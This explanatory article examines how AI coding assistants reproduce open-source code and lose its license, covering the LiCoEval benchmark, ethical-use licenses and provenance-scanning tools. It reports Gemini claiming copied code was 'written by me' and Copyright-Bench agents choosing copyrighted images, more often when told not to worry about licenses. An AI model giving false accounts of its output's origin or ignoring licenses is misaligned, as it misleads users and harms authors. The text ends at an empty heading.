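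Boilerplate probably explains most matches, but not all of them. GitHub still found 41 matches after removing boilerplate. In Meta's benchmark, eight other models worked from the same specifications as Claude Fable 5, and none exceeded 33% overlap with the original code. If the specifications had allowed only one sensible way to write the code, those models would have matched the originals too.

The remaining matches are concentrated in widely copied code. All 41 of GitHub's recitations appeared in at least ten different files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. They typically occurred near the start of a file, when Copilot had little context. In one case, it suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. The skeptic is right that widely copied code is often trivial, but the Quake function is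 widely copied too, and somebody may drop the notice each time they copy it.

Matches may also cluster. Colombo and colleagues found several times as many matches when the surrounding class already contained copyleft code, so a programmer who accepts one copied method may be more likely to be offered another from the same source. A team that averages one match a month could go half a year without any and then accept six methods from one GPL project in an afternoon.

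## Do assistants name the right license when they reproduce code?

Anyone who accepts copied code needs to know which license applies to it. Xu and colleagues built LiCoEval, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, to test whether language models can supply that information. The 14 models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's assistants. The test's method is still worth describing in detail because nobody appears to have run a comparable test since.

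### Ruling out coincidence

A model can match an existing function by chance, in which case it has no license to name. When a plaintiff can't prove that the defendant had access to a work, courts can still infer copying if the similarity is so striking that it rules out independent creation. Most AI companies don't disclose their training data, so Xu and colleagues looked for a measurable version of this standard.

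The researchers used WizardCoder, a model with 15 billion parameters and public training data. They took 10,000 Python functions from that data and another 10,000 that the model had almost certainly never seen. The unseen functions came from projects with restrictive licenses, which the builders of the training data had tried to exclude, and the researchers dropped any that resembled a function in the training data. For each function, they gave the model the code and comments that came before the body and had it write the body.

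The model came closer to the originals for functions it had seen. But text similarity alone didn't separate the groups, because a few of its answers for unseen functions matched the original perfectly. Xu and colleagues therefore counted an answer as strikingly similar only if it met four conditions:

- the body of the original function has more than 10 lines;
- the original's cyclomatic complexity is above 3, which means at least three decision points such as `if` statements or loops;
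- the text similarity is above 0.6 out of 1, on the highest of three standard measures;
- at least one comment is identical.

Matching comments suggest copying because people can phrase the same remark in many ways. WizardCoder rarely reproduced a comment from a function it hadn't seen, but it reproduced more than 15 comments each from some functions it had seen.

Twenty-four answers for seen functions met this standard, and none for unseen functions did. The researchers had chosen the thresholds after looking at these same answers, so a clean split was to be expected. They then tested WizardCoder and a second model, Poro-34B-chat, on 20,000 new functions, half of them unseen, and found 33 more matches, all from seen functions. The two models together made 20,000 attempts at unseen functions without a false match, so their true false-match rate is probably below about one in 6,700. The rate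 could be higher for a stronger model, which might write the same code independently more often.

Five experienced developers and three software lawyers then compared the 33 matches with the originals, without knowing where either came from. On average, they thought independent creation could be ruled out for 32 of the 33. That supports the standard, but Xu and colleagues only showed the panel pairs that had already met it. They included no independently written pairs, so the study can't show how often the panel would have called those copies too.

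The standard also misses a lot of copying, as its designers acknowledge. It excludes a long function reproduced without its comments, and a copy of a short function such as React's `is`. Across both rounds, only 57 of 30,000 answers for seen functions met the standard, or 0.19%.

### What LiCoEval asks

The benchmark consists of 4,187 Python functions from an archive of 173 million code repositories. Each function comes from a file with a license in its header and meets the standard's requirements for length, complexity and comments. Xu and colleagues checked 352 of the license labels by hand and found no errors. Apache-2.0 covers 62% of the functions, and copyleft licenses cover 27%.

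The benchmark starts with the most widely copied files, and its median function comes from a file that appears in 54 projects. Since models memorize repeated code more readily, the benchmark probably produces more matches than ordinary programming would.

LiCoEval gave each model one attempt at each function. If the output was strikingly similar to the original, the researchers asked the model for the license and compared its answer with the real one. The results therefore measure whether a model names the right license when asked, not whether it includes a notice unprompted. This test is more lenient than ordinary use, because a programmer isn't told which functions are copies and would have to ask about all of them. The researchers also didn't ask about code the model had written independently, so the results don't show how often it would name a license for code that needs none.

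*Insights and Analysis of Open-source License Violation Risks in LLMs Generated Code* comes closest to measuring how often assistants volunteer a license notice. It reports that 92.7% of files had no license declaration. After comparing the files with the licenses of their likely sources, the researchers concluded that 81.8% risked a violation. A volunteered notice can also be wrong. In *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, DeVault points out that the notice Copilot added to Quake's `Q_rsqrt` even named the wrong author, a "V. Petkov". He adds that the prompt was designed to provoke this output.

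### Results for 14 models

| Model | Strikingly similar answers | License named correctly | Copyleft matches | Copyleft license named correctly | LiCo score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% | 5 | 2 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% | 6 | 0 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 72% | 3 | 0 | 0.376 |
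| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 72% | 3 | 0 | 0.373 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 59% | 2 | 0 | 0.317 |
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% | 4 | 0 | 0.360 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% | 1 | 0 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% | 0 | – | 0.985 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 17 (0.41%) | 24% | 0 | – | 0.781 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% | 0 | – | 0.780 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 3 (0.07%) | 33% | 0 | – | 0.809 |
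| Llama-3-8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% | 0 | – | 0.714 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | – | 0 | – | 1.000 |

The three models at the top of the table scored highest of the 14 on a standard coding test. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of their answers were strikingly similar to the original code. GPT-4o named the right license for 74% of its matches, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for none of its 37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to name a copyleft license correctly.

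Xu and colleagues don't say whether they deleted the license text before prompting the models. They describe the prompt as including the file's header comments, which is where these files state their license. The shortest prompt is two lines long, which leaves room only for the function's first line and its description, so they must have deleted the license at least sometimes. Where they didn't, a model could have copied it from the prompt. DeepSeek's score of zero suggests that the prompts didn't usually include the license.

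### How the LiCo score works

The last column combines each model's results into one number. If *N* is the share of strikingly similar answers, *A*ₚ the accuracy on permissive licenses and *A*꜀ the accuracy on copyleft licenses, then

LiCo = [(1 − *N*) + 2*A*ₚ + 4*A*꜀] ÷ 7

Copyleft accuracy counts most because Xu and colleagues consider copyleft mistakes the riskiest. GPT-4o had 47 matches in 4,187 attempts, an accuracy of 0.85 on permissive licenses and zero on copyleft:

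(0.989 + 2 × 0.85 + 4 × 0) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.385

Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, had 20 matches, none of them with copyleft code. When there is nothing to measure, the formula assumes perfect accuracy:

(0.995 + 2 × 0.95 + 4 × 1) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.985

More than half of Qwen2's score (4 ÷ 7, or 0.571) is credit for copyleft code, although it had no copyleft matches. Llama-3-8B had a single match, named the wrong license for it, and still scored 0.714, well above Claude. The six models with no copyleft matches have the six highest scores. Xu and colleagues noticed that open general-purpose models did better than closed ones and suggested that transparency might be linked to compliance, but all three of those open models got full copyleft marks without having any copyleft matches.

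Claude's lead over the other closed models is also fragile, because it depends on two correct answers out of five, each worth 0.114 points. If Claude had got both wrong, it would have scored about 0.34, less than GPT-4o.

The number of matches hardly affects the score. Codestral had the most, with 91, and they lowered its score by only 0.003 points. A developer choosing a model is better off looking at the separate columns than at the LiCo score.

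### Why did models get copyleft licenses wrong?

The 14 models produced 435 matches, only 25 of them with copyleft code. The models named the right license for about 61% of the permissive matches and 8% of the copyleft ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter their models' output to avoid admitting that code came from a copyleft project. The researchers think this would be a bad idea because it would hide the legal risk from the users who bear it.

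Their data gives little support to this suspicion. Codestral, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and WizardCoder got all six of their copyleft matches wrong, even though their weights are public and people can run them without any filter on the company's servers. Claude, a closed model, got two right. A company could train a model to avoid such answers, which would affect the public weights too, but nothing in the results points specifically to that.

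Small samples can explain some of the zeros, but not all of them. If GPT-4-Turbo named copyleft licenses correctly half the time, it would still have a one in eight chance of getting all three wrong. But if GPT-4o had been as accurate on copyleft code as on permissive code, its chance of missing all six would have been 0.15⁶, or about one in 88,000.

Guessing better explains the gap in accuracy between permissive and copyleft matches. Apache-2.0 covers 2,596 of the benchmark's 3,073 permissively licensed functions. If the permissive matches have the same mix of licenses, a model that always answered "Apache-2.0" would be right on about 84% of them and on no copyleft matches. GPT-4o was right on 85% of its permissive matches, GPT-4-Turbo on 82%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 81%, and none of the three was right on any copyleft match. Across all matches, always answering "Apache-2.0" would have been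 as accurate as GPT-4o and more accurate than every other model that had a match except Qwen2.

This means that 74% accuracy is no evidence that GPT-4o identified where its code came from. It doesn't prove that the GPT models were guessing, because the published results don't show which wrong licenses they named. A different default answer might also explain the low scores. A model that always answered "MIT" would be right on at most 16% of the permissive matches, and one that always said the code was its own would score zero.

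Copyleft licenses are also harder to guess. The most common one in the benchmark, GPL version 2 or later, covers about a third of the copyleft functions. A model that recognized code as copyleft and always named that license would usually be wrong, at least if the researchers required the exact version. Claude couldn't have gotten its two correct answers by always saying "Apache-2.0". It may have learned which license goes with the code, or recognized the project from names in the code, but two answers are too few to tell.

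Copyleft code made up 27% of the benchmark but 6% of the matches, so the models were about six times as likely to match a given permissive function as a copyleft one. Some developers had filtered copyleft code out of their training data. The copyleft functions may also have had fewer copies online, or some products may have blocked the code from their output. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

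Xu and colleagues credit StarCoder2's careful license filter for its lack of copyleft matches, but the model had only 13 matches in total. Across all models, 6% of matches were copyleft. At that rate, a model with 13 matches would have a 46% chance of having no copyleft ones. The two Qwen models also had no copyleft matches among their 37.

If models do fail to connect code with its license, Xu and colleagues suggest putting the license after the code in the training data, so that the model has to predict the license from the code. They didn't test this. The change wouldn't help with a function whose copies appear under conflicting licenses, and a programmer might still have to ask for the license.

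### Asking where the code came from

A programmer could also ask an assistant for its source and look up the license there. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, tried this with Google's Gemini and with Bing CoPilot, Microsoft's search engine assistant (not GitHub Copilot). They gave both 278 coding tasks that had a known solution on the web, such as AES encryption in Java. They excluded tasks for which the assistant wrote only trivial code, which left 175 for Bing CoPilot and 173 for Gemini. Two people then compared the remaining code with each of the 1,520 links that came with it, looking for similar structure and, above all, the same variable names and fixed values.

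| | Bing CoPilot | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks with at least one likely source among the links | 115 of 175 (66%) | 11 of 173 (6%) |
| Links that led to a likely source | 213 of 1,006 (21%) | 14 of 514 (3%) |

Bing CoPilot did much better, but its users would have had to sort through many irrelevant pages. At least 49 of its links led to Getty Images, which sells stock photos. For 44 of the 115 tasks with a likely source, more than one page was a likely source, and those pages can have different licenses. Only 53 of the 213 likely sources were code repositories, where a programmer would expect to find a LICENSE file. Most of the others were tutorials or posts on question-and-answer sites.

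Even a close match doesn't prove that the code came from the linked page, since these assistants seem to look for links after they have written the code. The code itself rarely contains evidence of its origin, though one Python snippet from Bing CoPilot included the address of a page on the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and one of the links led to an identical snippet on that site. In *CodeGenLink*, a later paper on a tool for finding sources, Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025) conclude that few of the links are likely to be the true origin.

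When the researchers asked Gemini for its sources, it often answered that the code was "written by me". It gave more links when they asked where they could find more information about the code. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, gave no links even when asked for them directly.

Gemini's answer is worse than no answer, because a programmer who believes it will stop looking for the license. The claim also has no more basis than a guess at the license would.

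### Tests of newer models

*Style, Not Self* (2026) found that newer models were also poor at identifying where code came from. Models saw two solutions to the same programming problem and had to pick the one they had written, so random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Haiku was right 83.9% of the time when the other solution came from DeepSeek-V3, but only 31.5% of the time when it came from GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest solutions of the four models compared in full, did worse than chance against every opponent.

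The best explanation for these results is that models relied on surface features, such as how well a solution was documented. Recognizing their own code is a different task from naming the license of someone else's, but models that judge authorship by appearance might well judge licenses the same way, and the Apache header is very common in open-source code.

Some current models can still continue existing code nearly word for word. Cuadron and Gupta found this with Claude Opus 5.5, but they measured reproduction, not licenses. Repeating LiCoEval with such a model would be easy. Using equal numbers of functions under each license would also show whether the model can identify each license or just names the most common one.

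An agent that copies from a file it has opened doesn't need to remember the license, because it can check the file for a notice. The closest test of whether agents do this uses pictures instead of code. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had agents choose images for web pages, merchandise and investor presentations. The options were 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar-looking ones from a commercial stock library. None had watermarks, so an agent had to open a photograph's metadata to find out whether the photograph was free to use.

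The study tested 11 models released up to December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents picked copyrighted photographs even though every task had a public-domain alternative. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, agents picked them about as often as human volunteers without legal training. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced violations, but agents were still substantially more likely to choose copyrighted photographs than people given the same reminder. Open-weight models committed more violations when the user was in a hurry or said not to worry about licenses.

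The choice in this test was simpler than the one a coding agent faces. Each photograph had a one-line notice in a predictable place, and the agent only had to avoid the copyrighted ones. An agent that copies a function from an open-source project may have to find a LICENSE file several folders up, check whether the source file's header overrides it, and copy the notice into the new project.

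## What happens to ethical-use restrictions?

If an assistant reproduces MIT-licensed code without its notice, the author goes uncredited. If the code came from a project with an ethical-use restriction, the missing text also banned certain uses, and whoever receives the code can break that ban without having seen it. None of the tests of generated code described so far shows how often this happens. For now, the best evidence comes from how these licenses work, how scanners classify them, and what happens to similar restrictions when people reuse AI models.

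### What the licenses forbid

The JSON License, named after a common format for exchanging data, is the MIT License with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." It doesn't define good or evil.

The Hippocratic License is more specific. Version 2.0 bars any use that violates laws protecting human, civil, labor, privacy or environmental rights, among others, according to *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020), a critique of its drafting. Version 3.0 lets developers add optional clauses called modules, so two projects that use it can forbid different things. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021) describes one module that supports the movement to boycott Israel, another that forbids use by anyone who profits from goods produced in China's Xinjiang region, and another that requires clear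 information about supply chains.

Like the MIT License, the JSON and Hippocratic licenses reach later users through license text that accompanies the code. For example, the copy of the Hippocratic License on the website Third Bit requires all copies or substantial portions of the software to include the copyright notice and the license. The ethical-use restriction is part of that text, so anyone who omits the text also omits the restriction.

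The Open Responsible AI Licenses, or OpenRAIL, were written for AI models. They let people use, change and sell a model without paying a fee, as long as a list of use restrictions goes with it. One version comes from BigScience, the research project behind the BLOOM language model. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL M License* requires anyone who passes the model on to make the restrictions "an enforceable provision" of any agreement that covers it.

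BigCode, a research project organized by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, adapted this license for its code model StarCoder. OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates the adapted version to May 2023. The full text, in LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, lists 14 restrictions, including bans on breaking any law, exploiting minors, making malware, offering medical advice in place of a professional's, and fully automating decisions in law enforcement or immigration. A company can share the model under a license of its choice if that license includes these restrictions or a similar set with the same purpose. This works much like copyleft, but it passes on a list of forbidden uses instead of a right to the source code.

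### Why these licenses are not open source

Under the Open Source Definition, a license must not discriminate against any person or group (clause 5) or any field of endeavor (clause 6). The Xinjiang module excludes a group of companies, and a ban on automated immigration decisions excludes a field. The Organization for Ethical Source, which publishes the Hippocratic License, concedes that the license may be a "willful violation" of these clauses, but argues that the definition dates from 1998 and is too narrow for open source as people practice it today. BigCode also says its license isn't open source under this definition.

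Supporters of ethical clauses think the traditional view of software freedom overlooks the people that software affects. The Organization for Ethical Source argues that developers should consider those people's rights as well as the freedom of other developers and adopters. BigCode argues that a contract can forbid certain harmful uses everywhere, including in countries that have no law against them.

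The main argument against these clauses is that they would make it harder to build software from many packages. A product may combine hundreds of packages, which is manageable partly because nobody has to check what each one may be used for. If every package had its own list of forbidden uses, the company selling the product would have to check each customer against every list.

The clauses are also hard to draft. *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* points out that the license bans violating "any applicable laws" of so many kinds that it doesn't need to mention human rights law separately, and that courts try to find a meaning for every extra word. A clause that forbids only illegal acts adds little except grounds for the copyright holder to complain. The JSON License, by contrast, is so vague that nobody can say what it forbids.

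It may also be unclear who could enforce a restriction. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger. The victim, BigScience and the company may or may not have claims against the harasser. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License addresses this with a section on relief for the people harmed, which Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)* describes as perhaps the license's most unusual feature.

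### Would an assistant keep the clause?

Few projects use ethical-use licenses, so most code under them is probably too rare for a model to memorize. The exception would be a small, popular file that people paste into many projects, such as a JSON parser.

The code also has to get into the training data, which depends on how the dataset builders classify its license. Many of them use the license scanner ScanCode, whose public index, LicenseDB, shows how it classifies each license it recognizes. BigCode's list of the licenses it counts as permissive is on Hugging Face under the title *permissive licenses*.

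| License | ScanCode category | On BigCode's permissive list | Standard SPDX identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON License | Permissive | Yes | Yes |
| Hippocratic License 2.1 | Free Restricted | No | Yes |
| Hippocratic License 3.0 | Free Restricted | No | No |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | Proprietary Free | No | No |

LicenseDB uses the category "Free Restricted" for permissive-style licenses that restrict use. The JSON License seems to fit that description but is classified differently, so either the classification is a mistake or the maintainers decided that "Good, not Evil" isn't a real restriction. BigCode's list also includes a BSD license variant that doesn't license the software for use in nuclear facilities.

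It isn't clear which releases of The Stack used this list. A filter based on the list admits JSON-licensed code and excludes Hippocratic code if it detects the Hippocratic License. As with copyleft code, copies of Hippocratic code that have lost their LICENSE file may still get into newer versions of The Stack.

Once the code is in the training data, it can lose its license in all the ways that MIT code does. But an ethical clause can also disappear when the model writes a license. The JSON License is identical to the MIT License up to the sentence about good and evil, and the Hippocratic text on Third Bit grants permission in the same words as MIT. Because the MIT License is far more common, a model that starts writing one of these notices is likely to continue with the plain MIT text. The user would then receive a convincing notice that allows every use. This is a prediction based on how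 models generate text word by word, and a few well-known JSON-licensed files would be enough to test it.

### What happens to license labels in AI supply chains

The closest measurements come from three 2026 studies that compare the licenses of datasets, models trained on them, and GitHub applications that use those models. None examines generated code.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 dataset-to-model-to-application chains, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. They sorted the declared licenses into categories, including "ML License", which combines the OpenRAIL family with licenses such as Meta's for its Llama models. In 87,639 chains, the dataset, model and application all had a recognized license, so the researchers could check whether each category survived from one step to the next.

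Models kept the ML License labels of their datasets in 55.8% of cases, but applications kept those of their models in only 4.2%. In 77.9% of cases, applications replaced the model's ML License with a permissive license. StarCoder is typical. Of the 321 applications that use it and declare a recognized license, 314 dropped its label. Applications kept copyleft labels more often, in 39.0% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because software developers have had tools for tracking copyleft for decades but have none for tracking use restrictions.

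A dropped label doesn't always mean that someone broke the license. An application's own code can be under the MIT License if the application contains only an instruction to download StarCoder, whose license users must accept before they get access. BigCode also lets companies put the restrictions in their terms of service or product documentation, which the study didn't examine. Still, the 4.2% figure means that people who read only an application's license will rarely learn that the model has restrictions.

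The sample is also limited to popular models that declare their training data. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare theirs, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

Several of the same researchers also worked on *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026). For this audit, the team collected 124,278 supply chains and selected the 28,724 in which the dataset, model and application were all labeled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. They then used ScanCode to search each dataset, model and application for the full license text and a copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications.

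For the few models that had both, the researchers then checked whether applications using them kept the copyright notice. Applications kept it in only 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application (5.75%). The search required an exact match apart from punctuation and capitalization, so it would have missed reworded notices. As with StarCoder, some of the applications may only download the model and have no duty to include its notice.

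This audit excluded use-restricted licenses, but its results for permissive licenses are a useful comparison. Permissive licenses require little more than keeping the notice, and even that was rarely kept. There is no obvious reason to expect an ethical clause that depends on the same files to be preserved more often.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced each license to 23 terms, such as distribution and commercial use, and recorded whether it allowed, forbade or required each one. They counted a conflict whenever an application or model had a looser license than something it was built on. By this measure, 52% of 68,778 chains had at least one conflict.

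We can learn little about ethical-use restrictions from that figure, because the most common conflicts involved missing licenses or differences between MIT and Apache-2.0, which programmers routinely combine. Only one of the ten most common conflicts between applications and models involved an OpenRAIL license. In that conflict, which accounted for 0.89% of them, an application with no license used a model under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M.

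The researchers then reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40. Five of the confirmed conflicts involved MIT-licensed applications that used models under OpenRAIL licenses, and the developers fixed four of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen popular projects and a variety of licenses, so five out of 11 isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. But the fixes suggest that some developers omit the restrictions because they don't know about them. People are also unsure what these licenses allow. Questions about license terms made up 21% of the license discussions that Wang and colleagues sampled from model pages, compared with 4% of those from software projects.

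In all these chains, the application's code names the model, so a developer can look up the license. A function that an assistant reproduces from memory comes with no record of its source. If restrictions are lost even when the source is recorded, they are probably lost at least as often in generated code.

### What the later user never learns

A company that ships MIT-licensed code without the required notice can add the notice in its next release, and the license otherwise permits the use. But suppose an assistant reproduces a function from a project under the Hippocratic License without including the license, and the company builds it into software that helps employers illegally track union organizers. Adding the notice later would not make that use permitted or help the organizers. Had the developers seen the license at the start, they could have chosen another function or reconsidered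 the product.

A routine license scan may miss an ethical-use restriction. If the assistant left out the license, the scanner has no license text to find. If the assistant included the JSON License, ScanCode reports it as permissive, and a company that automatically approves permissive licenses will never review it. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License has no SPDX identifier, so a tool that recognizes only licenses on the SPDX list may report it as unknown. Even a correct label wouldn't show which of the license's modules apply.

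Losing the clause mainly affects people who would follow it if they knew about it. These include companies whose lawyers would reject the package, and developers like those who corrected their licenses after a stranger pointed out the conflict. The worst users, such as someone who wants to spy on workers, would probably ignore the license anyway.

### Restrictions on a model's own output

The licenses of some open code models also limit what people may do with the code the models generate. In BigCode's license for StarCoder, the licensor claims no rights in the output, but the user agrees not to break any provision of the license when using it. A programmer can therefore sell code written by StarCoder but can't use the model to write ransomware.

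Ordinary programmers are most likely to break the disclosure restriction, which requires anyone who places generated information, including code, in a public context to state clearly that a machine generated it. Read literally, this applies to a programmer who uploads a function generated by StarCoder to a public GitHub project. BigCode gives a narrower example, in which a company that offers a coding assistant based on the model must tell its users that the code is machine-generated.

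BigCode also says people can't use the model to generate code and attribute it to a programmer who didn't write it and doesn't know. Copilot did something similar when it credited Quake's `Q_rsqrt` to the wrong author. But the license forbids impersonation only "for purposes of deception", so an accidental false credit wouldn't break that rule.

The use restrictions in StarCoder's license apply to the person who uses the model, not to people who later receive the code it generates. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version of it must pass on the restrictions, but the license has no such rule for output. If a programmer delivers StarCoder's code to a client, the client hasn't agreed to the license and may never hear of it.

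The restrictions can spread through output in one way. The license treats any other model created by transferring patterns from StarCoder's output as a modification of StarCoder, so a developer who accepts the license and trains a new model on code from StarCoder must pass the restrictions on with the new model. Someone who later collects the same code from GitHub for training would have no way to know it came from StarCoder unless the original programmer had said so, and a note saying "machine-generated" wouldn't identify the model.

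BigCode has little technical control over how people use its model. The license reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigCode acknowledges that the model has no built-in way to do this. A company that hosts the model can cut off a customer's access, but nobody can remotely disable a downloaded copy.

Other people may still have claims to StarCoder's output even though BigCode gives up its own. BigCode warns that generated code may be subject to third-party licenses and expects users to check. If StarCoder reproduced a substantial piece of JSON-licensed code, the programmer would have to follow both BigCode's restrictions and the JSON license's rule that the software be used for good, not evil, but a client who received only the code wouldn't know about either.

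## Can tools trace generated code back to its license?

Tools can often find public code that resembles an assistant's output and report the license attached to it. They compare the output with a collection of existing code, so they don't depend on the model to supply the license. They can find the source only if the collection contains it and the copy is close enough to recognize, and the license on record may still be wrong.

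### How fingerprint matching works

Comparing generated code with billions of files character by character would take too long, so most tools compare short numerical summaries. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard setup of Winnowing, the algorithm that the scanner SCANOSS uses. The software removes comments and spaces, then cuts the remaining text into overlapping runs of five characters. It turns each run into a number called a hash, and identical runs always produce the same hash. To save space, it keeps only the smallest hash from each set of four neighboring hashes. The hashes it keeps are the code's fingerprints, and an index lists the files that contain each one.

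Any passage of eight characters contains four such runs. If two files share the passage, the tool keeps the same smallest hash from both, so they have at least one fingerprint in common. One shared fingerprint is weak evidence, because these hashes have only 65,536 possible values and unrelated files will often share a few by accident. The tool has to rank files by the proportion of their fingerprints that match the generated code.

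Some tools use tokens instead of characters, which makes the effect of small edits easier to see. Take these three lines:

```
width = right - left
height = bottom - top
area = width * height
```

They contain 15 tokens and therefore 13 overlapping runs of three tokens. If an assistant writes `w` instead of `width`, a search for the exact text of all three lines finds nothing, but nine of the 13 runs survive. Swapping the first two lines has the same effect: the program still works, the exact match fails, and nine runs survive. A common way to score the overlap is to divide the shared runs by all the different runs in either version:

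9 ÷ (13 + 13 − 9) ≈ 0.53

A tool that accepts scores above 0.5 would catch both edits. It would miss a copy in which the assistant had renamed everything, because every run contains at least one name. One remedy is to replace all names with the same placeholder before hashing. But then the three lines also match this code, which has nothing to do with rectangles:

```
profit = income - costs
hours = end - start
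bonus = profit * hours
```

Looser matching catches more disguised copies but also raises more false alarms. Matching longer passages reduces false alarms, because two programmers are less likely to write the same 50 lines by chance than the same three.

### GitHub Copilot's filter and code references

GitHub Copilot has had a public-code filter since June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it could block suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces. Tim Davis had the filter switched on when Copilot produced his matrix code. In *Code Suggestion Attribution*, Codeium, a competitor, described its rivals' method as simple exact matching and advertised its own system, which fingerprinted each line separately. GitHub now says its filter also catches near matches but doesn't say how close they must be.

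Copilot users, or the organizations that pay for their accounts, can set it to Block or Allow suggestions that match public code. According to GitHub, the Block setting compares each suggestion and its surroundings, about 150 characters of code, with public code on GitHub and hides the suggestion if it finds a match. The Allow setting shows the suggestion with a code reference that names the license it found and links to the matching file. In its announcement of code referencing, GitHub (2023) said that each search had 10 to 20 milliseconds to run, which leaves little time for elaborate comparisons.

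The index covers all public repositories on GitHub.com, but no private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it only every few months. In the editor, the reference for a suggestion appears only after the programmer accepts the code. Copilot doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

The references are also easy to miss. In JetBrains editors, Copilot writes them to the editor's general log file, where the programmer has to search for "[Public Code References]". GitHub's sample log is for FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. It lists two matching files, one under version 3 of the GPL and one marked NOASSERTION, which means that Copilot found no license. A programmer might wrongly conclude from the GPL match that the exercise itself is copyleft.

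Agents have weaker protection. Copilot's cloud agent, which works on tasks alone, gained code references in February 2026. But even if a company has chosen Block, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes) links to that log, so a reviewer can still find the reference later.

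GitHub's *Application card* for its agents warns that two other products may also output matching code despite the Block setting. One is Copilot CLI, which works from the command line and isn't on GitHub's list of products with code references. The other is GitHub Spark, which builds whole apps and gives no references to the original source. Spark users often can't program, so they are the least likely to recognize somebody else's code. Employers who choose Block for the editor therefore can't rely on it for the tools that write the most code with the least supervision.

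### Amazon, Google and the others

Amazon Q Developer keeps a reference log with the license, the matching source and where the programmer accepted the code. AWS's *Using code references* says references are on by default in most editors. In Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, the assistant doesn't support references and leaves out any suggestion that would need one.

Amazon's newer assistant, Kiro, has the opposite default. As of August 2026, references are off until a user turns them on, according to Kiro's *Code references*, and a company's administrator can keep them off for everyone. The setting is labeled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code when it is off, but the documentation doesn't explain this. If Kiro still provides the code and only hides the reference, the default is much worse for authors. Amazon also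 describes a reference as information about the source its assistant "used" to generate the code, but a similarity search can't establish that the assistant used that source.

Google's Gemini Code Assist cites a source when it quotes "at length", and for code the citation may include a license. *How Gemini Code Assist works* doesn't specify how long a quotation has to be. Users of Visual Studio Code can stop the assistant from suggesting code that matches a cited source. If the same code appears on several pages, Google tries to cite a popular one, according to *Generative Code Assistance*, but that page may be a tutorial that copied the code. The same document makes users responsible for complying with the license. In *AI license log*, a user of Google's IDX programming environment complained that it attributed code to outside sources when the code clearly came from the user's own project.

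Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor don't appear to have a comparable built-in check. The evidence for Cursor is a forum post, *Filter out Licensed Code like Copilot?*, in which a customer who programs for a financial technology company called the missing filter a "huge blocker" to adopting the product. Cursor may have added one since. Other companies could add a check without building their own index, because GitHub offers its code referencing to other AI tools through an API.

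| Product | What happens to matching code |
|---|---|
| Copilot in code editors | User or employer chooses to block or label it |
| Copilot cloud agent | Agent keeps it and labels it in the session log |
| Copilot CLI | May appear despite the Block setting |
| GitHub Spark | May appear despite the Block setting, with no reference |
| Amazon Q Developer | Labels it by default in most editors |
| Amazon Kiro | References off by default |
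| Gemini Code Assist | Cites long quotations; users can block them in Visual Studio Code |
| Claude Code, Codex, Cursor | No known built-in check |

Teams that use a product without a filter can scan its output themselves. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Generated Code and Open Source Licence Compliance*, describes how to connect license scanners to Codex so they run as part of the agent's work. He argues that scanning any later is risky because people often don't read an agent's changes in detail. He suggests ScanCode, among other tools, but it can't identify a function reproduced without its license. Identifying one requires a snippet scanner such as SCANOSS, which compares the code itself and works with any assistant's output.

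### Searching the web for a likely source

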